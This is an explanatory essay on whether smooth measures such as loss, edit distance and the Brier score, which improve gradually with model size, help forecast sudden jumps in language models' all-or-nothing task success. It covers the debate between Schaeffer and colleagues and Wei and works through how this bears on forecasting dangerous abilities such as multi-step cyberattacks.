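# Whether smooth underlying metrics reassure forecasters when harms depend on binary success

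## Two ways to score the same model, and why forecasters care

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can score them by measuring the probability a model gives to a correct answer, or by letting it answer and marking the result right or wrong. The probability tends to rise gradually as developers build larger models. The two methods sometimes give very different results for the same model, which matters to people forecasting dangerous abilities because a cyberattack or a recipe for a toxin either works or fails. Researchers disagree about whether steady progress on the probability measure should reassure those forecasters.

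Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, discuss LaMDA, a family of language models that Google built in several sizes. The models were given tasks such as a modified form of arithmetic and unscrambling the letters of a word. As model size increased to about 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), the probability that the models gave to the correct answers rose, but they still got nearly every answer wrong. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen no benefit from making the models larger. Above that size, accuracy rose too.

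### Tokens, log-likelihood and loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

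The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. Reversing the sign and averaging over the n tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better:

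loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 20%. The loss, in natural logarithms, is 1.61, and the model will produce the complete answer about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of a hundred questions. If a larger model raises the probability per token to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69 and the model succeeds 3% of the time. At 90% per token, the loss is 0.11 and the model succeeds 59% of the time. Success on complete answers can therefore seem to jump even when the probability of each token rises gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this relation to argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score.

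The loss interests forecasters because it follows a trend. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss on general text falls as a power law in the size of the model, in the amount of data and in the computation spent on training. For model size N the relation is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. For computation the exponent is about 0.05, so ten times as much computation, well allocated, lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Those are small gains, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a series of cheap models, draw a straight line through their losses on logarithmic axes and read off the loss of an expensive model that nobody has built yet. Researchers call relations of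 this kind scaling laws.

The word "law" overstates how firm this relationship is. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before reaching zero, and later work has replaced their exact exponents. The reason for the power law is also unsettled. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats it as an open question, while Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite recent work that attributes it to the way models pack many features into a limited internal space. Extrapolating a loss curve therefore relies on a very long record of regularity, without an agreed theory that predicts when the regularity should end.

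People use the word "loss" for two different measurements. Kaplan and colleagues averaged loss over a broad collection of web text, while Wei and colleagues measured it on the correct answers to particular tasks. A power law for the average does not guarantee a power law for each task within it. On the LaMDA tasks where the models had to write out an answer, the task loss improved even at small model sizes, but its curve bent noticeably at about the size where scores began to rise. On multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of the right and wrong options rose together, and accuracy climbed only once the two had separated. The log-likelihood of the correct answer can therefore rise while the model still rates the wrong answers about as likely.

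### Marking an answer right or wrong

Most early reports of sudden abilities used two scoring methods. Exact match gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the target text and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Guessing among four options earns 25%, so when models completely lack an ability, their scores form a flat line at 25% on such a test and usually at zero on exact match.

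Task success is scored 1 if the model accomplished the whole task and 0 if it didn't. Averaging these scores over many attempts gives a success rate. A smooth measure changes gradually as models improve. One example is log-likelihood. Another is edit distance, which counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) illustrates the appeal of partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 is wrong but much closer than −9.34.

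For longer jobs, such as breaking into a computer network, evaluators can divide the work into milestones, score each one separately, and report the share that a model completes. They also use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled human takes to do it. The time horizon is a hybrid, since evaluators build a gradual scale from pass-or-fail results.

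### The surprise of 2022

Two papers from 2022 framed the debate. Both concern models that are long obsolete, but the papers are still useful for the distinctions they drew.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a paradox in which developers could predict a large model's general performance well before training it, but not which specific things it would be able to do. Its best-known example is addition with GPT-3, a model family from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model family, behaved similarly on a broad multiple-choice exam. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, barely above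 guessing, while the 280-billion version scored 60%.

A model's average performance can change smoothly even when its performance on a particular task changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are far more predictable than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. The analogy explains why the two patterns are compatible, but not why a given ability arrives when it does, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew.

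The combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities also affects developers' incentives. Because loss is predictable, a developer can work out in advance roughly how much general improvement a given budget will buy, which makes a large training run a safer investment and speeds up development. But the developer cannot list the new abilities, including harmful ones, that will come with that improvement, so the consequences of development are hard to foresee.

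Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its lasting name later that year. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. As models get larger, the score stays near chance until some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. The threshold is not fixed, because better data or training methods can give a smaller model the same ability. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while older models more than twice its size did not.

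They also knew about the rising probabilities, since their own appendix contains the LaMDA measurements. They denied that these measurements helped anyone predict the scale at which the marks would start to climb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the definition, alongside the objection about metrics. Berti and colleagues surveyed the literature and found no consensus on what emergence means, but most of the dispute is still about this older, narrower sense of the term.

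### Sharp, unpredictable, dangerous

Discussions of emergence often conflate three claims about a new ability: that it arrived sharply, that nobody could have predicted it, and that it is dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues separated sharpness from unpredictability. An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds the concern that a dangerous ability could appear suddenly and leave little time to respond.

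Sharpness is a property of a curve and depends on what the researcher plots on each axis. Anyone can check it afterwards by looking at the graph. Unpredictability depends on the evidence and methods a forecaster has at a given date, and the only convincing test is to make the forecast before the result is known. Danger depends on what people or machines could do with the ability in the real world, which no scaling curve shows.

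A change can be abrupt without being unpredictable or harmful. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, and GPT-3's progress in addition was sharp but harmless. Harm can also grow without any jump. In experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, the toxicity of model outputs rose smoothly with model size. Forecasters can also badly misjudge ordinary progress. According to CSET, participants in a forecasting competition organised by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley greatly underestimated in 2021 how well language models would perform on certain tests a year later. Their next round of forecasts was much more accurate.

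Showing that a gradual curve lies beneath a sudden one is direct evidence about how sharply an ability appears. It is evidence about predictability only if a forecaster could have found the gradual curve beforehand and known how to convert it into a success rate. Any conclusion about danger needs further argument. Public discussion has not always kept these questions separate. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps consider the concern about unpredictable emergent abilities settled. According to CSET, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives went further and described the 2022 emergence paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

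### What forecasters would do with a warning

Developers need forecasts to decide what to train and release. If they expect that a model could find and exploit serious software flaws, they can tighten security around it, build safeguards before launch or restrict who may use it. Governments move more slowly. They may need to write rules, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, or fund defences, and they often depend on developers for information about models still in training.

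Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need warning because good tests take a long time to build. CSET cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drafting and scoring plans for biological attacks. The model did not appear to help. But designing and running the study took almost a year from the release of GPT-4, the OpenAI model being tested. If the model had helped, evaluators would have found out long after the public could use it.

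Forecasters want lead time, the time between a justified warning that an ability is coming and its arrival. They look for it in proxies and precursor abilities. A proxy is a smooth measure that they use to predict success on a task before they can observe it. For example, they can track the log-likelihood of a correct solution that no current model can write unaided. A precursor ability is an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, so its arrival can serve as a warning.

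Both scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or extra computation. CSET notes that asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. Forecasters who rely on weak elicitation may therefore predict that an ability will arrive later than it does. A failed test shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not get the model to succeed.

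Three positions have formed on what smooth measures are worth to such people:

- Smoothness removes the surprise: the underlying probabilities improve steadily and predictably, so forecasters who track them need not fear that a dangerous ability will appear from nowhere.
- Only task success matters for risk: harm follows from completed attacks and working weapons, so steady progress among models that still fail says little about when one will succeed.
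- Smooth measures still give usable warning: they do not measure harm themselves, but forecasters who have tested how they relate to task success can use them to gain lead time.

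## The case that smooth metrics remove the surprise

The best-known argument for the reassuring view comes from a paper that Schaeffer and colleagues first posted on 28 April 2023. It won one of two main-track awards for outstanding papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). The idea came from a lecture on emergent abilities. Schaeffer noticed that many of the claimed abilities seemed to appear only when researchers scored the models in particular ways (Stanford HAI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, 2023).

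If the scoring rule turns gradual improvement into a jump, as the paper argues, a forecaster who knows the rule can calculate where the jump will occur.

### From a falling loss to a sudden success

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and their argument needs only a loss that falls smoothly. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of getting a single token right:

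p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the researcher awards a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its success rate is

success(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

A researcher could instead score the same answers by edit distance. Leaving aside surplus and missing tokens, the expected edit distance is the length of the answer times the chance of getting any one token wrong:

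edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

Edit distance grows in proportion to the error per token, whereas the success rate shrinks geometrically with the length of the answer.

Take an answer of five tokens and suppose that every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss. (This is much faster than real progress on general text. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.)

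| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The first tenfold increase improves edit distance the most but raises the success rate by less than two percentage points. The third improves edit distance less but raises the success rate by 23 points. For the same models, a plot of success rate is nearly flat and then climbs steeply, while a plot of edit distance declines steadily.

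The example also shows how forecasters can use smooth metrics. Suppose that only the two smallest models exist. They would score about 0 and 2 on a test of a hundred questions, which gives little hint of how the next model will do. But a forecaster who has measured their losses, 1.6 and 0.8, can extrapolate to a loss of 0.4 for the next model. Because the logarithm of the success rate is −5 times the loss, the forecaster can then calculate a success rate of 14% before anyone trains the model.

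Long answers make the effect worse, but they are not its only cause. In a 2024 AIhub interview, Miranda, one of the three authors, pointed out that the exponential bends the curve even when the answer is a single token.

### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The grade jumps at a threshold, when the correct option becomes the most probable one. On a question with two options, successively larger models might give the correct one probabilities of 40%, 45%, 55% and 60%, which earn grades of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The grade changes only between the second and third models, although the probability rises at every step. If many questions in a test cross the threshold at about the same model size, the average score jumps as well.

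The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade probability forecasts, removes the threshold. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct outcome, so lower is better. The four models above would score 0.36, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.16. The score improves as a model gives more probability to the correct outcome, even if it still gives more to the wrong one.

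### How a small test hides a small success rate

The smallest step a test can register is one divided by the number of questions, so a test with a hundred questions cannot register a success rate between zero and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test and compare it to tossing a coin. After one toss, the observed share of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias.

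On a hundred-question test, the smallest model in the table has a 97% chance of scoring zero. The next model is about 55 times more likely to answer any question correctly, but it will still score zero on roughly one such test in six. If both score zero, a researcher could easily conclude that neither has the ability and that it appears suddenly in the third model. With 10,000 questions, the researcher would expect about three correct answers from the smallest model and more than 180 from the next, and would see the improvement.

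A score of zero is weak evidence that an ability is absent. A model that fails all of a hundred questions could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Edit distance has less of this problem because every token in every answer provides some evidence.

Adding questions is a good remedy when they are easy to produce, as with arithmetic problems, which a computer can generate and mark without limit. But the number required rises steeply with the length of the answer. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts for each success on a five-token answer and about ten million on a ten-token answer.

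Gaps between model sizes can have a similar effect. In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the one below it. Even a fairly gradual improvement will look abrupt if it happens within a gap that wide.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Part of this explanation predates 2023. BIG-Bench researchers had noticed that accuracy on a task in their benchmark of more than 200 tasks could jump while cross-entropy did not. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in LaMDA on all six BIG-Bench tasks they checked. Schaeffer and colleagues used this observation to predict what would happen if they changed the metric or enlarged the test set.

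"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested the GPT-3 family, because its models had produced the most prominent examples of sudden improvement and anyone could query them. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers were marked right or wrong, performance on those with four or five digits rose sharply at the largest model size. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, the improvement was gradual, so the difference in shape could only have come from the scoring.

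Next they kept the strict marking and generated more questions. Every model in the family, including the smallest, performed above chance on both tasks. The effect of length also matched the derivation. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, while edit distance worsened roughly in proportion to length.

This is strong evidence about sharpness, at least for arithmetic, but it is less clear whether the gradual curve measures progress towards addition. Edit distance counts wrong digits regardless of their place value, so 978 and 376 are equally close to the correct answer, 378. A model could also improve its score by estimating the first digit and working out the last, without learning to carry. The curve would then rise smoothly because the model was learning easier skills, and a forecaster would still have to guess when it would learn to carry.

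### The BIG-Bench claims

The other models with reported emergent abilities were mostly private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability appeared suddenly in a model family, it should do so under any reasonable metric. If the choice of metric caused the jumps, they should appear mostly under a few metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" searched BIG-Bench results for emergence using a formula that the BIG-Bench team devised. The formula divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next, so it gives a high value when a few steps contain most of the change. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks preferred, at most five showed possible emergence. Because a high value only suggests a jump, the paper also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled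 by hand. The abilities on that list appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of the abilities appeared under just two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

The 92% figure needs some care because, if researchers score most tasks by exact match or multiple choice, most emergent abilities will appear under those two metrics even if the metrics don't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task and that the jumps did not appear under the others. That supports their case, but their direct comparison using LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published, is more convincing. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they recalculated the results with the Brier score.

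Wei and colleagues had reported apparent counterevidence. In 2022 they rescored three tasks that required written answers with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They concluded that strict marking could not fully explain the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a measure can give partial credit without being smooth. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's answer with those in a reference text and multiplies the results. The answer "hello there general" scores zero against an identical reference because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, BLEU and one version of ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues' appendix does not analyze BLEURT in this way, so their reply covers only part of the evidence.

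They also suggested that some of the reported jumps may have been flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to about 88,000. Either way, a researcher who looks through that many curves should expect a few to resemble a jump by chance.

### Making abilities "emerge" in vision models

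For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abilities appearing suddenly in them. Miranda called this the reverse of the language experiments, since the team started with a lenient score and replaced it with a strict one.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the team enlarged the compressed layer, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. They then invented a score, the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

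The researchers produced similar jumps in two other kinds of network. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, classified handwritten characters with gradually rising accuracy, but accuracy appeared to jump when the team awarded a point only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly. An older type of image network showed the same pattern with handwritten digits. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. A network that is right about 80% of single digits will get all ten in a set right about 11% of the time, and one that is right about 99% of them will do so about 90% of the time.

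These experiments prove that a harsh score is enough to produce a curve like the published ones, but they cannot show that harsh scores produced all of them. A sudden change in the model itself would produce a similar curve.

### From a smooth curve to a forecast

Public accounts of the paper stated its conclusion broadly. Stanford HAI published its article on 8 May 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter that warned of unpredictable models with emergent capabilities and called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The article said readers need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Schaeffer said such a system might still have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Koyejo, the paper's senior author, later told Quanta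 Magazine that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

That goes well beyond the experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how the curves of existing models would change if someone changed the score, the number of questions or the length of the answers, and they confirmed those predictions. They did not forecast how often a larger, untested model would succeed. They could have simulated such a forecast by fitting a curve to the three smaller models and using it to predict the success rate of the largest, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Instead they compared the measured curves with their formula and reported a qualitative match.

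CSET credits the paper with a method that could directly predict sudden changes in arithmetic scores. The formula connects the two kinds of score, but CSET also notes that researchers developed the alternative metrics only after discovering the jumps. A forecaster has to choose the task and the smooth measure before any model has shown the ability. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when, so she considered the abilities still unpredictable.

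The same lead and senior authors were more cautious a year later. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability on multiple-choice tests.

### Limits that the paper states itself

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages produced by the score, but they did not rule out real ones. They could not query several of the models in which these abilities had been reported, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher. They also discussed two ways real jumps might arise. The scaling law might have a break, after which the loss falls at a different rate. Or models might learn language as separate skills, so that a task becomes possible only when a model is large enough to have learned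 every skill it requires.

Some evidence points to genuine changes. Wei and colleagues found a bend in LaMDA's loss curves that a single power law would not produce. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta that the literature still showed discontinuities on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. If the trend in a smooth metric can change, a forecaster who extrapolates it from small models may miss the change.

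The derivation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that neither assumption is true but defended the formula as an approximation that gives curves of roughly the right shape. That is enough to explain a past jump, but a forecaster needs a specific number, and the formula's estimate can be badly wrong.

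For the earlier model with an average loss of 0.8, the formula gives a success rate of 1.8%. If half the questions are easy for the model, with a loss of 0.02, and half are hard, with a loss of 1.58, the average is still 0.8. But the model answers about 90% of the easy questions correctly and almost none of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of about 45%. When a model samples answers according to its own probabilities and its loss varies between questions, the true success rate is always higher than the one calculated from the average loss. A forecaster who relied on the average would therefore expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it did. Calculating the success rate question by question avoids this error, but it requires a reliable forecast of the loss on every question, which the scaling laws for general text do not provide.

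Finally, the paper leaves open which metric people ought to care about, saying that the best one arguably depends on human preferences. It recommends continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, and large tests for anyone who prefers strict marking. Miranda defended partial credit by comparing it to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still earns some marks. Wei has replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Partial marks make sense in school because a pupil's working shows what they have learned, but they don't help a bank customer whose balance is wrong because of the same mistake.

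## The case that only task success matters for risk

In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei granted that some abilities that appear suddenly under exact match improve smoothly under another metric. He argued that their sudden appearance still matters because exact match is often closer to what people want from a model. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance would count half of its digits as right, while a score based on the numerical difference would rate it nearly perfect. Wei also worried about how partial credit would affect research, since researchers tend to work on whatever raises their benchmark scores.

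The same reasoning applies to harm. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, gives the attacker no access if it crashes before it opens the system, even if it is only a few characters away from working. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest that for some dangerous abilities most of the harm to society may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold. Their examples include reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and assembling a dangerous protocol from scattered biological information. Improvement beyond such a threshold may matter much less than crossing it.

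People who hold this view don't think the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues drew are the ones that matter for safety. They can still accept all of those curves, and even agree that AI as a whole improves gradually.

### A task with thirty steps

The formula behind the mirage argument also supports the reply to it. Schaeffer's team used it to show how steady improvement on each token can look like a jump on whole answers. Now replace the tokens with the steps of a cyberattack, such as finding a vulnerable machine, getting into it and gaining an administrator's rights. Suppose that the attack has 30 steps, that every one must work, that errors are independent and that the attacker cannot retry a failed step. Then

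success rate = (1 − error per step)^30

| Error per step | Average number of steps that would work | Chance that all 30 work | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 0.12% | about 800 |
| 10% | 27 | 4% | 24 |
| 5% | 28.5 | 21% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 29.25 | 47% | 2 |

Each row halves the error of the row above. The gains in per-step accuracy shrink from 10 percentage points to 5 and then 2.5, while the gains in complete success grow from 4 points to 17 and then 26. Smooth improvement on individual steps therefore produces a sharp rise in complete success. A model that gets 24 steps right is almost useless to the attacker, while one that gets about five more right succeeds nearly half the time.

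Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model's progress to that of an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once they approach a metre. Barak praises the paper by Schaeffer's team but does not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require solving a series of smaller problems, and a mistake in one can make the later steps fail.

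One objection is that the curves look steep because researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale, which compresses large increases into a short distance. Wei replotted one of the 2022 curves on an ordinary scale and still found a jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic scale, because developers increase the size of their models by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

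Wei accepted that accuracy might rise continuously if someone trained a model at every size. But nobody does, and the scores below the threshold would still be flat, so extrapolating from them would not show at what size the rise begins.

### The metric depends on the worry

A researcher can describe the same four models in another way, by asking how long a task each one completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues discuss a formula for this. If a model's error per step is ε, the number of steps n that it completes with probability q is

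n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

The models in the table can complete tasks of about 3, 7, 14 and 27 steps with a 50% success rate. This length roughly doubles each time the error halves, with no jump near 30 steps. So the same series of improvements shrinks the error, raises the success rate steeply and doubles the task length at a steady pace.

These descriptions are all correct, but they suit different concerns. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within each interval, so improvements matter less to her as the success rate approaches 100%. The other wants the agent to take on the longest job it can finish with a tolerable error rate, so he keeps benefiting from better models. Similarly, a particular network's security depends on whether a model can complete the attack that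 would breach it, while a government planning years ahead may care more about how quickly the length of attacks that models can complete is growing. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric "necessarily implies a point of view on how AI capabilities matter".

That conclusion also creates a difficulty for people who consider only task success, because a success rate is closer to harm than a loss is but still doesn't measure it. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a test that records how often a model misbehaves. Expected harm is that frequency multiplied by the severity of the misbehaviour, which may be greater in more capable models. Halving the frequency while tripling the severity would raise expected harm by half, but the test would record an improvement. Anyone who rejects log-likelihood because it leaves out what people care about has to ask whether a pass rate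 does too.

### What a given loss means

A more basic problem with using loss to judge danger is that its units do not correspond to anything a defender needs to know. A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do at that loss, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether the next model could break into a computer or copy itself to another one. Fogelson and colleagues write that loss has an information-theoretic interpretation but does not directly describe performance on a real task.

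Wei described the difference between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities as night and day. He wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

Wei still thought that finding a smooth metric would be very significant if it could be used to predict the metric that people care about more. He suggested that researchers could measure loss and accuracy in a series of small models, extrapolate the loss to a large model, and convert the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact match or multiple choice.

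Wei's position is therefore conditional and narrower than the claim that only success matters. It also describes the evidence as of 2023. If researchers later show that the conversion works for some class of tasks, then by his criterion the smooth metric is informative for that class.

The conversion also requires the underlying metric to be smooth, and LaMDA's loss on individual tasks was not always smooth. Wei's clearest example was transcribing English into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which represents the sounds of words. The loss on that task had a kink that he thought would have been hard to predict.

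Barak describes a cleaner case from his own research on parity problems, in which a network has to learn whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. During training, the error and the loss both fell abruptly, although the weights on the relevant inputs had been changing more gradually. A researcher could track this steady improvement only by knowing which inputs were relevant. The problem is small and artificial, and the changes were over training time instead of model size, so it is weak evidence of how often large language models behave this way. It does show that a gradual process inside a network need not produce a gradual loss curve.

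Some trends even reverse as models get larger. According to Wei, asking small models to write out their reasoning makes them perform worse than answering directly, because they confuse themselves, but it makes large models perform much better. A forecaster who had tested only small models would have advised against the technique. On a few other tasks, performance falls across several model sizes and then rises sharply. Wei doubted that any change of metric would make those curves look smooth or predictable.

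### Metrics found in hindsight

Early benchmark designers chose exact match and multiple-choice accuracy before they knew how scores would change with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues applied edit distance and the Brier score after others had reported the jumps. Critics can fairly call this order a weakness, because almost any rising curve can be made straight by stretching parts of the vertical axis. In the 30-step example, taking the thirtieth root of the success rate recovers the gradual curve, but a forecaster has to know that the task has 30 steps.

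Before anyone has carried out an attack, forecasters can only guess how many steps it takes. With an error rate of 5% per step, a model would complete a 20-step attack 36% of the time and a 60-step attack 5% of the time. A forecaster who didn't know which length was closer to the real one could not say whether the model was already dangerous. Barak makes the same point about complex tasks in general, arguing that people may not know how to break them into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved them.

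*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adopts this view. It argues that the existence of a gradual measure indicates that a model's learning is predictable if researchers can identify the right measure in advance, but does not refute the idea that some abilities are emergent. Finding such a measure can be very difficult, and the paper finds too little evidence to conclude that one exists for every ability that researchers have called emergent. It also considers an accurate decomposition unlikely to be available for several abilities of interest.

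Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an abrupt transition to very powerful AI, made this argument before the dispute over metrics, in a late 2021 debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time on the measures they cared about. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Later researchers identify the right metric and find that the growth rate was the same in both years.

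Yudkowsky drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that a country either has a bomb or doesn't, with no slightly worse bomb arriving first as a warning. Christiano expected most technologies to have weaker versions that people would notice. Here they disagreed about whether the underlying progress is gradual, which rescoring the outputs of old models cannot settle.

The strongest form of the complaint about hindsight has a good answer. Marking answers right or wrong is familiar, but it isn't obviously more natural than giving partial credit, and teachers do both. Examiners might well use the probabilities a pupil assigns to different answers if they could read them as easily as researchers can read a model's. Edit distance and the Brier score are also general-purpose measures that existed long before the argument about language models. Schaeffer's team did not invent a new measure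 for each task to remove its jump.

This makes the choice of metrics defensible, but it doesn't show that they work for forecasting. Researchers could test whether the two metrics were chosen in hindsight to suit the data by fixing them now and applying them to future benchmarks. If scores improved gradually on most of them, the charge would be hard to maintain. But even this would show only that the new curves were smooth. To meet Wei's condition, someone would have to use the early part of a curve to correctly predict how often a later model will succeed. Sceptics can fairly ask which abilities anyone has predicted this way.

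### Sudden but foreseeable

The case for task success is convincing on one point. If harm requires a completed attack, a gradual decline in error does not soften the change from attacks that nearly always fail to attacks that often work, so a smoother graph alone is no reason to feel reassured.

The change may still be predictable. A forecaster who knows that the attack has 30 steps can extrapolate the error and calculate the next model's success rate, just as with the five-token answers. The jump would be just as steep and harmful, but defenders who knew which model would make it could repair vulnerable systems or restrict access first. If they knew only that some future model would make it, they would have much less information to act on. The table would be the same in both cases.

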